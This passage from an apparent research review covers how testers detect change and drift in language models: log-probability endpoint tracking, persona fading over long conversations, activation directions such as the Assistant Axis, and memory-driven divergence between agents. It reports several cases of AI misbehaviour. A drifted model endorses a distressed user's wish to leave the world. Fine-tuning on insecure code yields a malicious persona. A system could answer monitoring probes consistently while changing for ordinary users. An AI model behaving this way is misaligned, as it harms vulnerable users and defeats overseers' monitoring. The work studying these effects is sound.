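All of these audits need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for Claude or GPT. Outsiders can still compare an endpoint with its own past. *You've Changed* (2025) collects text from one endpoint at different times and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. But to find out when a change happened, an auditor has to repeat the test often, and long outputs are expensive. Running the kernel test every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

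*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost of detecting model changes to 14 cents. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Because these vary between identical requests, the method averages them and applies a permutation test to the averages. On 290 altered versions of five small models, it ranked a real change above a false one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the kernel test. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

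Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint would undergo 8,760 hourly tests in a year, and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would produce about 438 false alarms. They instead reported a change only when the difference between one day and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. If a provider introduced a new version gradually over several weeks, the daily differences might stay below that threshold.

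There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, though most of the tracked endpoints served such models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. At the average rate, they would have had about six changes, with about a 0.3 per cent probability of having none by chance, so they seem to have been steadier than most.

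Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the researchers' questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case on the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

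Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them. The method searches for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model can then alter how often each one appears. These near-ties also make questionnaire answers unreliable. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that uses only the output.

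Testing a model through a developer endpoint may not cover the product that most people use. In three incidents in 2025, people using Grok on the social network X got a version with a modified system prompt. An endpoint test of the same model without that prompt might have found nothing wrong.

### Different outputs and different character

A failed two-sample test shows that the output distributions differ on the chosen prompts, not that the systems differ in warmth, caution or any other trait. A quantised model may choose different words but make the same decisions, and a tracker that records one token after the letter "x" gives no information about how a system treats an angry customer. The distance between distributions is also only a loose guide to behaviour. On coding problems, the kernel distance between two endpoints accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in how far their accuracy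 differed.

The kernel determines what the test measures, so a tester can choose one that captures the behaviour of interest. If the kernel compares replies only by whether they grant a refund, the distance between systems depends only on how often each grants one, and a significant result means that their refund decisions differ. The kernel can instead use a judge's scores for warmth, but any errors the judge makes will affect the result.

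The drawback of a narrower kernel is that the test ignores everything else. A cheap and sensitive check is good for flagging possible changes, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest using theirs to trigger fuller investigations. The tester would then repeat the personality test and compare the scores with those from before the change.

### Version identifiers and reference prompts

Comparing scores over time requires a record of which version produced the earlier ones. A provider can point a general name such as "gpt-4o" to a newer version at any time, while a dated identifier such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is supposed to stay with one version. If agreeableness falls between January and June under the general name, the cause may be an announced upgrade that the tester missed. Under the dated name, an upgrade should not be the cause, so the tester can look for changes in the serving software, the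 system prompt or the test itself. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change on that dated endpoint between June and December 2025, though only monitoring can show whether a provider keeps the same version under a dated name.

Dated versions also let a tester separate the effects of a version change from those of the passage of time. While both versions are available, the tester can interleave runs of the old and the new. Once the provider retires the old version, nobody can collect baseline runs from it.

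With fixed reference prompts, a tester can ask the same questions on every date, whereas the questions in public conversation records vary with who is using the system. The tester should save the exact prompts, settings and full replies, because a score alone cannot be re-marked when a better judge becomes available. It is also wise to keep some prompts private. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and answer only those consistently, which would hide from the tester a change that ordinary users experienced.

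## Drift during long conversations

A system can also change within a single conversation. For example, an AI tutor that at first refuses to give away exam answers might give them away by the fortieth message. The weights stay the same, so apart from chance and server effects, any change must come from the growing context. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. They suspected that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows because it receives a smaller share of the model's attention (how much each earlier token counts in computing the next one).

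Testers can follow such changes by repeating a question or questionnaire, by having outside raters score the text, or by recording the model's internal activity. *SPASM* (2026) repeats open questions and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift at turn $t$ is the cosine distance between that answer and the first one:

$$\mathrm{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}\big(\mathrm{emb}(r_t),\ \mathrm{emb}(r_0)\big)$$

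Cumulative drift is the sum of the distances over all turns. Like distances between profiles, these distances are never negative, so the tester needs to compare them with the distances between answers to the same question in fresh conversations.

### Steady self-reports and fading behaviour

Self-reports and outside ratings can differ for the same conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to act as people with strong, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and also tested the models without a persona. The models rated themselves on a 12-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three LLM judges, which did not see the persona instructions, then rated the models' text on the observer version of the questionnaire.

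In the first experiment, each model described a workday and completed the questionnaire in 50 separate runs per condition. The researchers wrote each persona as ordinary text, as ratings on seven-point scales, and as reworded text in a different order. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variation in self-reports, and its format accounted for 0.5 per cent. Another 6.8 per cent was unexplained, including differences between runs.

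The persona's share is large partly because the researchers designed the personas to be far apart. The tiny share for format is also misleading, because format affected the personas in opposite directions. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 points in the text format and 15.1 in the scale format, while the strong persona scored slightly higher in the scale format. These effects partly cancel when averaged over personas, and the statistical model had no separate term for them.

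The second experiment consisted of 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each, with a partner who asked simple, neutral questions. The researchers took measurements at turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Outside rating, turn 6 | Outside rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
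| Low symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Self-reports barely changed, while outside ratings of the strong and moderate personas fell. For the strong persona, the drop ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 points for GPT-5.1.

Steady self-reports are weak evidence of steady behaviour here, because the model could see the persona description each time it answered. It could give answers that matched the description even if it had stopped acting on it. Without a persona, the models reported moderate symptoms but showed almost none in their text, so the two measures differed from the start.

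The outside ratings also have problems. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved to topics that gave the models fewer chances to show symptoms. Each rating also covered all the text up to that point, and the judges may have treated long texts differently from short ones. If they averaged over the text, the strong persona's last six turns would have scored about 11.4 on their own, so its behaviour would have faded more than the table suggests. But if long texts made symptoms harder to notice, it would have faded less. Agreement between the judges fell too, from an ICC of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists broadly confirmed the judges' ratings, but only for 20 of the workday descriptions from the first experiment.

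In a follow-up, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) removed the problem of text length by having four judges rate each four-turn segment of a 28-turn conversation separately. They used four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating fell from 27.5 in the first segment to 7.6 in the last. The fitted trend implies a drop of about eight points between the first two segments and about 2.4 points per segment after that.

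Leins and colleagues also found that repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. Because reminders helped, a lack of opportunity to show the persona in these conversations does not fully explain the low ratings. An instruction tailored to the symptoms that had faded slowed the decline by 87 per cent. However, the model that wrote these instructions was given the judges' scores on every item, so the instructions were partly tailored to the test itself.

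Neither study compared the models with people who have ADHD. A person who has already described forgetting their homework may have no reason to mention it again, so their ratings could also fall. Comparing the models with human conversations of the same length would show how much of the decline is specific to models.

### Self-reports that rise

Self-reports can vary between runs. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested six models acting as patients from five published case reports. The models completed a standard eating disorder questionnaire, scored from 0 to 6, in 50 runs per condition. The standard deviation was only 2 to 4 per cent of the average score for five of the models, and 7.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B.

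These steady scores were inaccurate, averaging 0.7 to 1.8 points above the real patients' scores. For one woman with a purging disorder, the published score was 2.64, while the models' averages ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. The models gave nearly maximum scores for concern about weight and body shape in every case, however severe the disorder. This ceiling also helps explain the low variation.

Haase and colleagues then tested five of the models in a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, giving them a questionnaire after every third exchange. Scores rose significantly in four models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 0.09, which could be chance. The rise was largest for dietary restraint and very small for concern about body shape, where scores were already near the maximum. Scores that have little room to rise can hide drift as well as run-to-run variation.

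The conversation covered three topics in random order, so the rise cannot be due to one topic always coming last. But all three topics were about eating, the models took the questionnaire three times, and the study included no conversation of equal length on another subject. The rise could therefore come from discussing eating at length, repeated testing or the length of the conversation.

Outside ratings did not consistently match the models' self-reports. Both rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but ratings of GPT-5.4's conversations fell while its self-reports rose. The three judges also agreed poorly with one another in the first experiment, with ICCs from 0.14 to 0.43. A rise of a tenth of a point in self-reports is therefore weak evidence of a change in behaviour, even when it is statistically significant.

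### Drift and reactions to a situation

A personality score can change sharply without any drift. *PTCBENCH* gave four models and two agent frameworks a Big Five questionnaire before and after placing them in a described situation. The situations were six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or graduation. Divorce and unemployment had the largest effects. When the situation was a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60.

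The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The paper reports changes of more than 12 points in several of Claude Sonnet 4's traits after divorce, but its summary table gives an average coefficient of only 0.07, the smallest for any of the six events. Rises in some traits and falls in others may partly cancel out in the average.

Whatever their size, these changes are reactions to context. The prompts explicitly told the models to consider the situation, and a person asked to imagine a divorce would probably report more worry too. Harry and Feng's equation for personality can separate such reactions from drift if it includes a term for time:

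$$Y_t = \tau + s(X_t) + g(t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $g(t)$ is any change that remains when the situation is the same. *PTCBENCH* estimates only $s(X_t)$, the response to the situation, and leaves long conversations to future work.

Returning to the original situation can separate the two. Suppose a pupil tells the tutor about a death in the family, and the tutor becomes gentler. If it is as strict as before when the pupil goes back to algebra, it has adapted to the situation. If it now gives away an answer that it would have refused at the start, it has drifted. The death may well have caused the drift, but the change has outlasted the situation that produced it. (If a saved note carries the change into a new conversation, that is an effect of memory.)

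### A direction inside the model

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a kind of behaviour, then measure how far each reply lies along it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for the difference between a model's usual assistant persona and other characters, using the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

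They began with 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and pirate. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. An LLM judge identified the replies in which the model really played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those replies. They did the same for replies that the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary average and the mean of the role averages:

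$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{\bar{h}_t \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

Here $R$ is the number of roles the model fully played, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $\bar{h}_t$ is the average over the tokens of the reply at turn $t$. The position $p_t$ is high when the activations resemble those of the ordinary assistant and falls as they move towards other characters.

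Lu and colleagues tracked this position in conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and a simulated user, with 100 conversations on each subject. The position stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

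The users' messages largely explain the difference. Practical questions, technical explanations and requests for edits kept the models near the assistant end. The models moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or demanded that the models describe their inner experience. The meaning of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the models' position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position changed from the previous reply.

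These figures are compatible with the model simply reacting to context. If its position depended only on the latest message and noise, the change in position between replies would depend on both the latest message and the one before it. The latest message alone could then explain about 10 per cent of the change if neighbouring messages had fairly similar effects (a correlation of about 0.55). Coding conversations may stay steady because each message is another coding request, while therapy-like ones may shift because the user reveals more distress as they go on.

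The movement also reversed in one conversation. Qwen's position fell when a user told it to play a broker of insider information, then returned to the assistant range after several requests for ordinary explanations. Qwen had answered the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

Drift caused by context can still matter to users. In one simulated conversation, Llama moved gradually away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations from falling below a set level on the axis, Llama suggested contact with other people instead. The same method reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour rather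 than just correlating with it.

### Trait-specific directions

The Assistant Axis cannot show which character a model is moving towards. In Qwen, angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies. An AI tutor could also become much more flattering while remaining a recognisable assistant.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, address single traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and produces two contrasting groups of replies. The persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

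$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar{h}_{\text{trait shown}} - \bar{h}_{\text{trait absent}}$$

A tester can calculate a reply's position along this vector the same way as for the Assistant Axis. Chen and colleagues used such vectors to detect shifts that fine-tuning caused in sycophancy, the tendency to make things up, and other traits. Later researchers built ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait. A tester could use the agreeableness vectors to check whether the tutor's replies become more agreeable during a conversation, without interrupting it with a questionnaire.

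### Limits of internal measures

These methods need access to the model's activations, which usually means having its weights. Outside testers therefore cannot use these methods on Claude or GPT. Lu and colleagues tested three models, none of which was a frontier model, and all ran without a reasoning mode.

A tester also cannot compare positions directly across models. Training gives each model its own internal coordinates, so a two-unit fall in Qwen is not equivalent to one in Llama. Lu and colleagues instead compared how the roles lined up along the main dimension in each model, and found correlations above 0.92. On the third dimension, however, Gemma's arrangement had almost nothing in common with Qwen's or Llama's. A tester can compare models more safely by dividing each model's movement by the ordinary variation in its own assistant replies, though equal movements on that scale may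 still produce different behaviour.

The choice of direction also matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between assistant and role-play, but only as a measuring scale, since other directions could serve as well. Lu and colleagues' persona dimensions explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so behaviour could change in ways these dimensions don't capture.

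Internal measures and outside ratings can also disagree. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took Qwen 3 32B after a long coding session and pushed its activations back towards the assistant end of the axis. Its position recovered, but an LLM judge's ratings of its answers fell slightly instead of recovering. They tried this at only one layer with three strengths, so another intervention might have worked.

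### Conversations of equal length

To separate drift from the effects of topic, a tester needs control conversations of the same length. Suppose pupils send the tutor the same poor essay early or late in a conversation, after either ordinary homework questions or messages about distress. The table shows how warm the tutor's feedback might be on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Conversation before the essay | Essay at turn 2 | Essay at turn 40 |
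|---|---|---|
| Ordinary homework | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Messages about distress | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Only part of the 1.2-point rise from the first cell to the last is drift. A rise of 0.6 appears after a single distressed message, so it is an immediate reaction to the topic. Another 0.1 comes with length alone, as the homework conversation shows. The remaining 0.5 builds up only when the distressing topic continues. A tester who compared only the first and last cells could overstate the drift. As in other tests, each cell needs several runs and several versions of the conversation.

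Repeated testing needs a control because a model given a questionnaire at turns 6, 12 and 18 may copy its earlier answers or treat the conversation as a personality test. A second group of conversations, tested only at turn 18, would reveal this. The tester can also ask the questions in a copy of the conversation at each point and then discard the copy, so that the original continues without the test.

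Ding and colleagues used such copies to study 57 real coding sessions. They asked models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and had a judge rate from 0 to 3 how far the answers kept to the usual assistant manner. The control was meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. In a main test using one long session, the real session lowered the rating by at least 0.30 points more than the filler did in 17 of 23 models. In nearly all of them, there was no difference on factual questions, such as seven times eight.

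The change mostly came early and did not build up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from its control by 0.68 points after one step of the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same difference by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the difference declined slightly over time. It hardly changed when the software replaced older parts of a session with a summary. Real sessions from unrelated work shifted the answers about as much as the session itself. The models therefore seem to have reacted to being in a coding session, and the particular history mattered little.

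Filler text controls for length but is a poor control for topic, because it has no topic. The comparison with unrelated sessions is more informative, although most of those sessions also involved coding. The 23 models also had to continue a transcript that a Claude model had written, so some may have imitated Claude's manner. The size of the effect also varied by judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average difference over all sessions was 0.17 points with the main judge, but five judges gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17. The differences between models were more consistent. Every judge found larger shifts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

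## Agents built on the same model with separate memories

A change within one conversation normally disappears when the conversation ends, because the next one starts from a fresh context. An agent with memory can carry the change into later conversations. Ana's and Ben's assistants run on the same weights and started with the same instructions, so any lasting difference between them has to come from what each has stored in memory.

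### How stored text returns to the context

A memory system writes notes and later retrieves them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, describe the process as

$$M = W(H), \qquad r = R(M, q), \qquad y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid q, r)$$

Here $W$ turns the history of past conversations $H$ into a store $M$, and $R$ retrieves the items $r$ that seem relevant to a new message $q$. The model $\pi$ then samples its reply $y$ with both $r$ and $q$ in its context.

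Many agents also have a persona file, which the software loads regardless of what the user asks. *SemaClaw*, an agent framework by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), keeps the agent's identity in a file called SOUL.md. It also retrieves notes from earlier sessions and condenses long sessions into summaries. Zhu and colleagues warn that errors in these summaries compound silently, because later steps rely on the summary after the original text is gone. If a summary records Ana's passing complaint about a long answer as a lasting preference, the agent may shorten every later answer.

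A simple model shows how chance can make such differences permanent. Suppose an assistant starts with two notes, one recommending short answers and one recommending long ones. In each conversation it follows a note picked at random, then adds another of the same kind. With $s$ short notes and $l$ long ones,

$$P(\text{short answer}) = \frac{s}{s+l}$$

The first conversation moves this probability from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Each copy of the assistant therefore settles on its own share of short answers, with every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

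If the assistant starts with ten notes of each kind, the standard deviation of the final shares falls from 29 to 11 percentage points. A detailed persona file might limit divergence in the same way. Real agents also merge and delete notes, and their users correct them, so they may diverge more or less than the copies in the model. The average share across all copies in the model stays at 50 per cent, so a tester who tracked only the average would miss the divergence.

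There is good evidence that memory narrows an agent's answers. Tan and colleagues gave six models 1,000 open-ended questions, each with a long history that contained a real user's preference on a related subject. Each model answered every question ten times, and an LLM judge grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user. Across five memory systems, the entropy of the answers (a measure of variety) was on average 34 per cent lower than without memory. With memory, all ten answers were equivalent for about 34 per cent of questions, compared with about 6 per cent without it.

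Putting the whole history into the context hardly changed the average variety of answers, so the narrowing seems to come from how the memory systems select and present information. The amount of narrowing also depended on the memory system. GPT-6-Sol gave 3.67 different kinds of answer per question without memory, 2.81 with MemoryOS and 2.16 with mem0. Two agents with identical histories could therefore behave differently just because they use different memory software.

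Tan and colleagues chose questions with many possible answers, where the stored preference was a natural choice, so the effect on ordinary questions is probably smaller. They also measured variety rather than personality. If trait-related behaviour responds in the same way, memory will make each agent more consistent and make agents with different users differ more. Both effects would raise the intraclass correlation.

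### Fifty agents in ten repeated worlds

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated society ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total, because what happens in a single run may be due to chance. The society had 50 agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had its own fixed persona and started with an empty memory, to which it could add notes.

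The agents had no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or talk in group spaces, and the software woke any agent that had done nothing for 30 minutes. The researchers did not fix the random seeds, and the ten worlds differed only because of random sampling and its effect on the timing of turns.

At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the researchers saved a copy of every agent, including its persona, memory and conversation history. They tested these copies, rather than the running agents, on 40 tasks that produced 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

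In every world, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. The researchers counted a pair as lasting if the two agents were in contact for at least seven consecutive hours. Each world had about 81 such pairs out of a possible 1,225. The table shows how often the same pairs formed again.

| Worlds in which the pair formed | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs were equally likely | Expected given each agent's number of partners |
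|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

For the last column, the researchers shuffled the partners within each world but kept each agent's number of partners the same, because sociable agents will meet again more often by chance. Still, 23 pairs formed in four or more worlds, nearly twice the expected number, so something about those agents made them likely to pair up.

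However, 370 of the 544 pairs that formed at least once did so in only one world, and an observer of a single run could not have told which pairs would recur. The finding may also be specific to the model. When agents with the same personas ran on Llama 4 Scout in ten worlds, no pair formed in four or more.

Broader features of the worlds were steadier. Of 37 measures, such as how densely connected the agents were, 32 met the researchers' criterion for stability. The criterion was lenient, allowing a standard deviation of up to 71 per cent of the average, but the typical figure was only 17 per cent for the 31 measures the researchers show.

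Similarity in battery scores did not predict which agents would pair up. The tone of their first exchanges predicted this somewhat better. Two agents whose expressed emotions or traits were similar and unusually strong formed a lasting pair about 1.2 to 1.3 times as often as average. But tone added almost nothing to a prediction based on how much the two agents had talked in the first hours.

An agent's personality battery scores at the first checkpoint predicted the average expression in its writing on 199 of 241 trait scales, but on only two of 11 emotion scales. The persona therefore seems to set the traits that appear in an agent's writing, while the emotional tone of that writing depends more on other things.

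These averages pool all ten worlds, and Alisch and colleagues do not report how far apart the ten copies of each agent scored on the battery. Their results show which social outcomes recur, but not how much identical agents diverge in personality. They cite a 2024 study by Takata and colleagues in which initially similar agents developed distinct measured personalities by interacting. Interpreting such a result requires knowing how much the scores would have differed without interaction.

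### Swapping personas and memories

If Ana's assistant scores as warmer than Ben's, swapping only their notes can show whether the notes are the cause. The notes are responsible if the warmth moves to Ben's assistant, but not if it stays with Ana's. Each assistant serves as its own baseline because nothing else about it changes. Comparing their average scores cannot separate the effect of the notes from that of the persona file or the rest of the set-up.

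Alisch and colleagues tried this in a separate world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. Its battery scores lay about 14 standard deviations outside the range of the ordinary agents. The researchers combined its persona with the memories of 20 ordinary agents, and its memory with their personas. The table shows the average distance from the centre of the ordinary group, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

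| | Ordinary agent's memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The authoritarian memory alone closed 59 per cent of the gap between the ordinary agents' 0.19 and the authoritarian agent's figure, and the persona alone closed 53 per cent. The paper's abstract gives about 60 per cent for both. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was small.

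When the researchers plotted the scores on their two main dimensions, the swapped agents lay between the two originals. These distances alone do not show this, because the swapped agents could have moved just as far towards some third kind of behaviour.

The agent with both the persona and the memory is at 0.90, below the 0.98 expected if the two effects added up. Distances need not add exactly, but some overlap is likely because the authoritarian agent wrote its own notes. If those notes describe its character, a memory swap also transfers part of the persona.

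The main weakness is that all 20 pairs used the same authoritarian agent. Its scores were so extreme that even a partial shift was easy to detect, but swapping memories between two ordinary agents might change their scores too little to measure. Other evidence suggests that the persona matters more than memory. Alisch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wilson and colleagues in which the persona specification had the strongest influence on deployed agents. The relative influence of persona and memory probably depends on how much each differs between the agents.

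The researchers also swapped agents' memories and conversation histories inside a running world, leaving the personas in place. An ordinary agent with the authoritarian agent's memory and history took no actions in 24 hours, compared with 49 when the run continued unaltered. This matched the authoritarian agent's behaviour, since it had already stopped acting by then. Behaviour transferred less completely in the reverse swap, where the authoritarian agent became active again but took only four actions.

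A third live swap involved two active agents called Leonard and Jacquelynn. With Leonard's memory and history, Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 messages instead of 53, and 37 per cent of them went to Leonard's former regular partners. One of those partners sent Leonard's account 574 messages in the unaltered world. After the swap, it sent that account none and sent Jacquelynn's account 30. When the researchers swapped only the pair's personas, the agents' activity levels shifted, but the traits in their writing did not move towards each other's.

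These results suggest that stored history can override a persona in live behaviour, at least for some agents. However, the conversation history moved along with the notes, so the model may partly have been continuing the pattern of the transcript, as it does when it copies earlier answers in a questionnaire. Each condition also ran only once, so it is unclear how much two unaltered continuations would have differed.

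### Same profile, different history

*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) uses pairs of agents with the same public profile but different recorded histories. In the paper's example, two agents called Mara are both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, interests and personality summary. One has never been to Asia, and the other lived in Kyoto for three years. If a user asks where Mara found the best matcha in Kyoto, the first should reject the premise and the second should answer from its history.

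An agent that has only the profile cannot get both cases right. Suppose $m$ histories share a profile $s$, and no reply to question $q$ is acceptable for more than one of them. The agent receives the same input in every case, so its replies $a$ follow the same distribution. If $A_i$ is the set of acceptable replies for history $i$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(a \in A_i \mid q, s) \le 1$$

The average success rate is therefore at most $1/m$, or 50 per cent for a pair. The same reasoning applies to personality. If two agents share a model, persona and settings and have empty memories, their behaviour has the same distribution, and any difference in their scores is due to noise.

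He and Yu ran a pilot with two pairs and 22 questions, ten of which could distinguish the histories. With only the profile, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored zero, because nearly all their replies fitted neither history. With access to the history in various forms, both scored between 87.5 and 100 per cent. Ten questions are too few to rank the ways of supplying the history. The scoring software relies on keywords and patterns that nobody has yet checked against human judgement. He and Yu plan a full test with 25 pairs and about 10,000 questions but have not yet run it.

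The test measures whether an agent keeps to its recorded history, not whether it has a distinct personality. Both Maras could score perfectly and still be equally warm, cautious and talkative. But the pairs would also suit a personality study. If the two Maras took the same trait battery and their scores differed by more than noise, the cause would have to be their histories.

### Agents on a public platform

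Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and reply to one another, offers a much larger sample but much less control. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026) collected 41,300 posts from the site in February 2026, sorted them by meaning into five clusters, and used GPT-4o to write a persona for each cluster. The persona descriptions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to posts from their own cluster and 0.35 to posts from the others. The researchers also had the five personas hold a nine-turn discussion and matched 75 per cent of the messages to the right persona, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

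This shows variety in the posts but reveals little about individual agents. The researchers clustered posts regardless of who wrote them, so an agent that discussed philosophy one day and software faults the next could appear in two clusters. The method also returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, even if the population has no natural groups. GPT-4o wrote each persona from the posts in one cluster, so a closer match to that cluster is to be expected. The 75 per cent figure describes these simulated personas, not the Moltbook agents.

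The causes of the variety are also impossible to separate, because owners give their agents different instructions, the agents may run on different and undisclosed models, and they read and answer one another's posts. Two agents could sound alike because they share a model, because their owners wanted the same thing, or because both picked up a popular style. Following the same accounts over time would at least show whether an agent's earlier posts predict its later ones.

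### An experiment to isolate divergence

Measuring how far identical agents diverge requires control over everything except their histories. A suitable experiment could have five parts:

1. *Identical starts.* The tester makes 50 copies of one agent, with the same model version, persona file, settings and memory software, and with nothing in memory.
2. *Separate histories.* The tester writes ten sets of user messages, each covering a month, and gives each set to five copies. The copies must not talk to one another. Some messages will fit badly with the replies, but a simulated user that adapted to each reply would give every copy a different experience.
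3. *Memory-wiped controls.* The tester duplicates every agent and deletes the duplicate's memory. Differences between the duplicates' scores show how much noise to expect. A third version gets unrelated notes of the same length, in case any long text in the context changes the answers.
4. *A common test battery.* Saved copies of all the agents take the same behavioural tests, with several wordings and repeated runs, in random order.
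5. *Swaps.* The tester exchanges memories between agents that have diverged and checks whether the difference follows the memory.

For one wording of the test, the score of copy $c$ with message set $h$ in run $k$ is

$$Y_{hck} = \mu + H_h + C_{hc} + \varepsilon_{hck}$$

where $H_h$ is the effect of the messages, $C_{hc}$ is the lasting effect of chance events in one copy's history, and $\varepsilon_{hck}$ is variation between runs. If $H$ has a variance of 0.06 and $C$ a variance of 0.03, users' messages account for two-thirds of the lasting differences between agents and chance for the rest. Comparing only Ana's assistant with Ben's could not separate the two, because each has a different user and there is only one copy of each.

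Agents that talk to one another should be counted by group rather than individually. In the fifty-agent study, each agent's history depended on what the other 49 did, so the 500 histories across ten worlds provide only ten independent repetitions.

### Which unit has the personality

This experiment treats the agent as the thing that has a personality, but other units are possible. Beckmann and Butlin discuss them as answers to the philosophical question of which entity, if any, has the mind-like states that people attribute to language models. A tester interested only in behaviour has to choose between much the same units.

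The model is the simplest candidate. The usual objection is that the same model behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires would predict its behavior.

A second candidate is the single conversation, or virtual instance. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them, so its earlier processing directly affects its later replies. Beckmann and Butlin tested this with Qwen 3 32B after a conversation had led it to call itself a "ghost in the machine". They edited only the stored results for the model's own earlier replies and left the transcript unchanged. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The unedited model always gave the ghost description, and the edited one always called itself a language model. An agent's notes carry only text from one conversation to the next, so its conversations are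 less closely connected than the turns within each one.

The third candidate is a recurring persona, a stable pattern of behaviour that a model can enter in many conversations. In some experiments, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code also made it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. Different kinds of harmful training data seem to lead to much the same malicious persona. On one version of this view, each appearance of a persona in a conversation is a separate individual, while on another, all its appearances in the same model belong to one individual.

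Beckmann and Butlin regard the single conversation and both versions of the persona view as serious options and do not choose between them. (Chalmers prefers a thread, which continues even if the service switches models partway through a conversation.) The choice of unit changes what counts as inconsistency:

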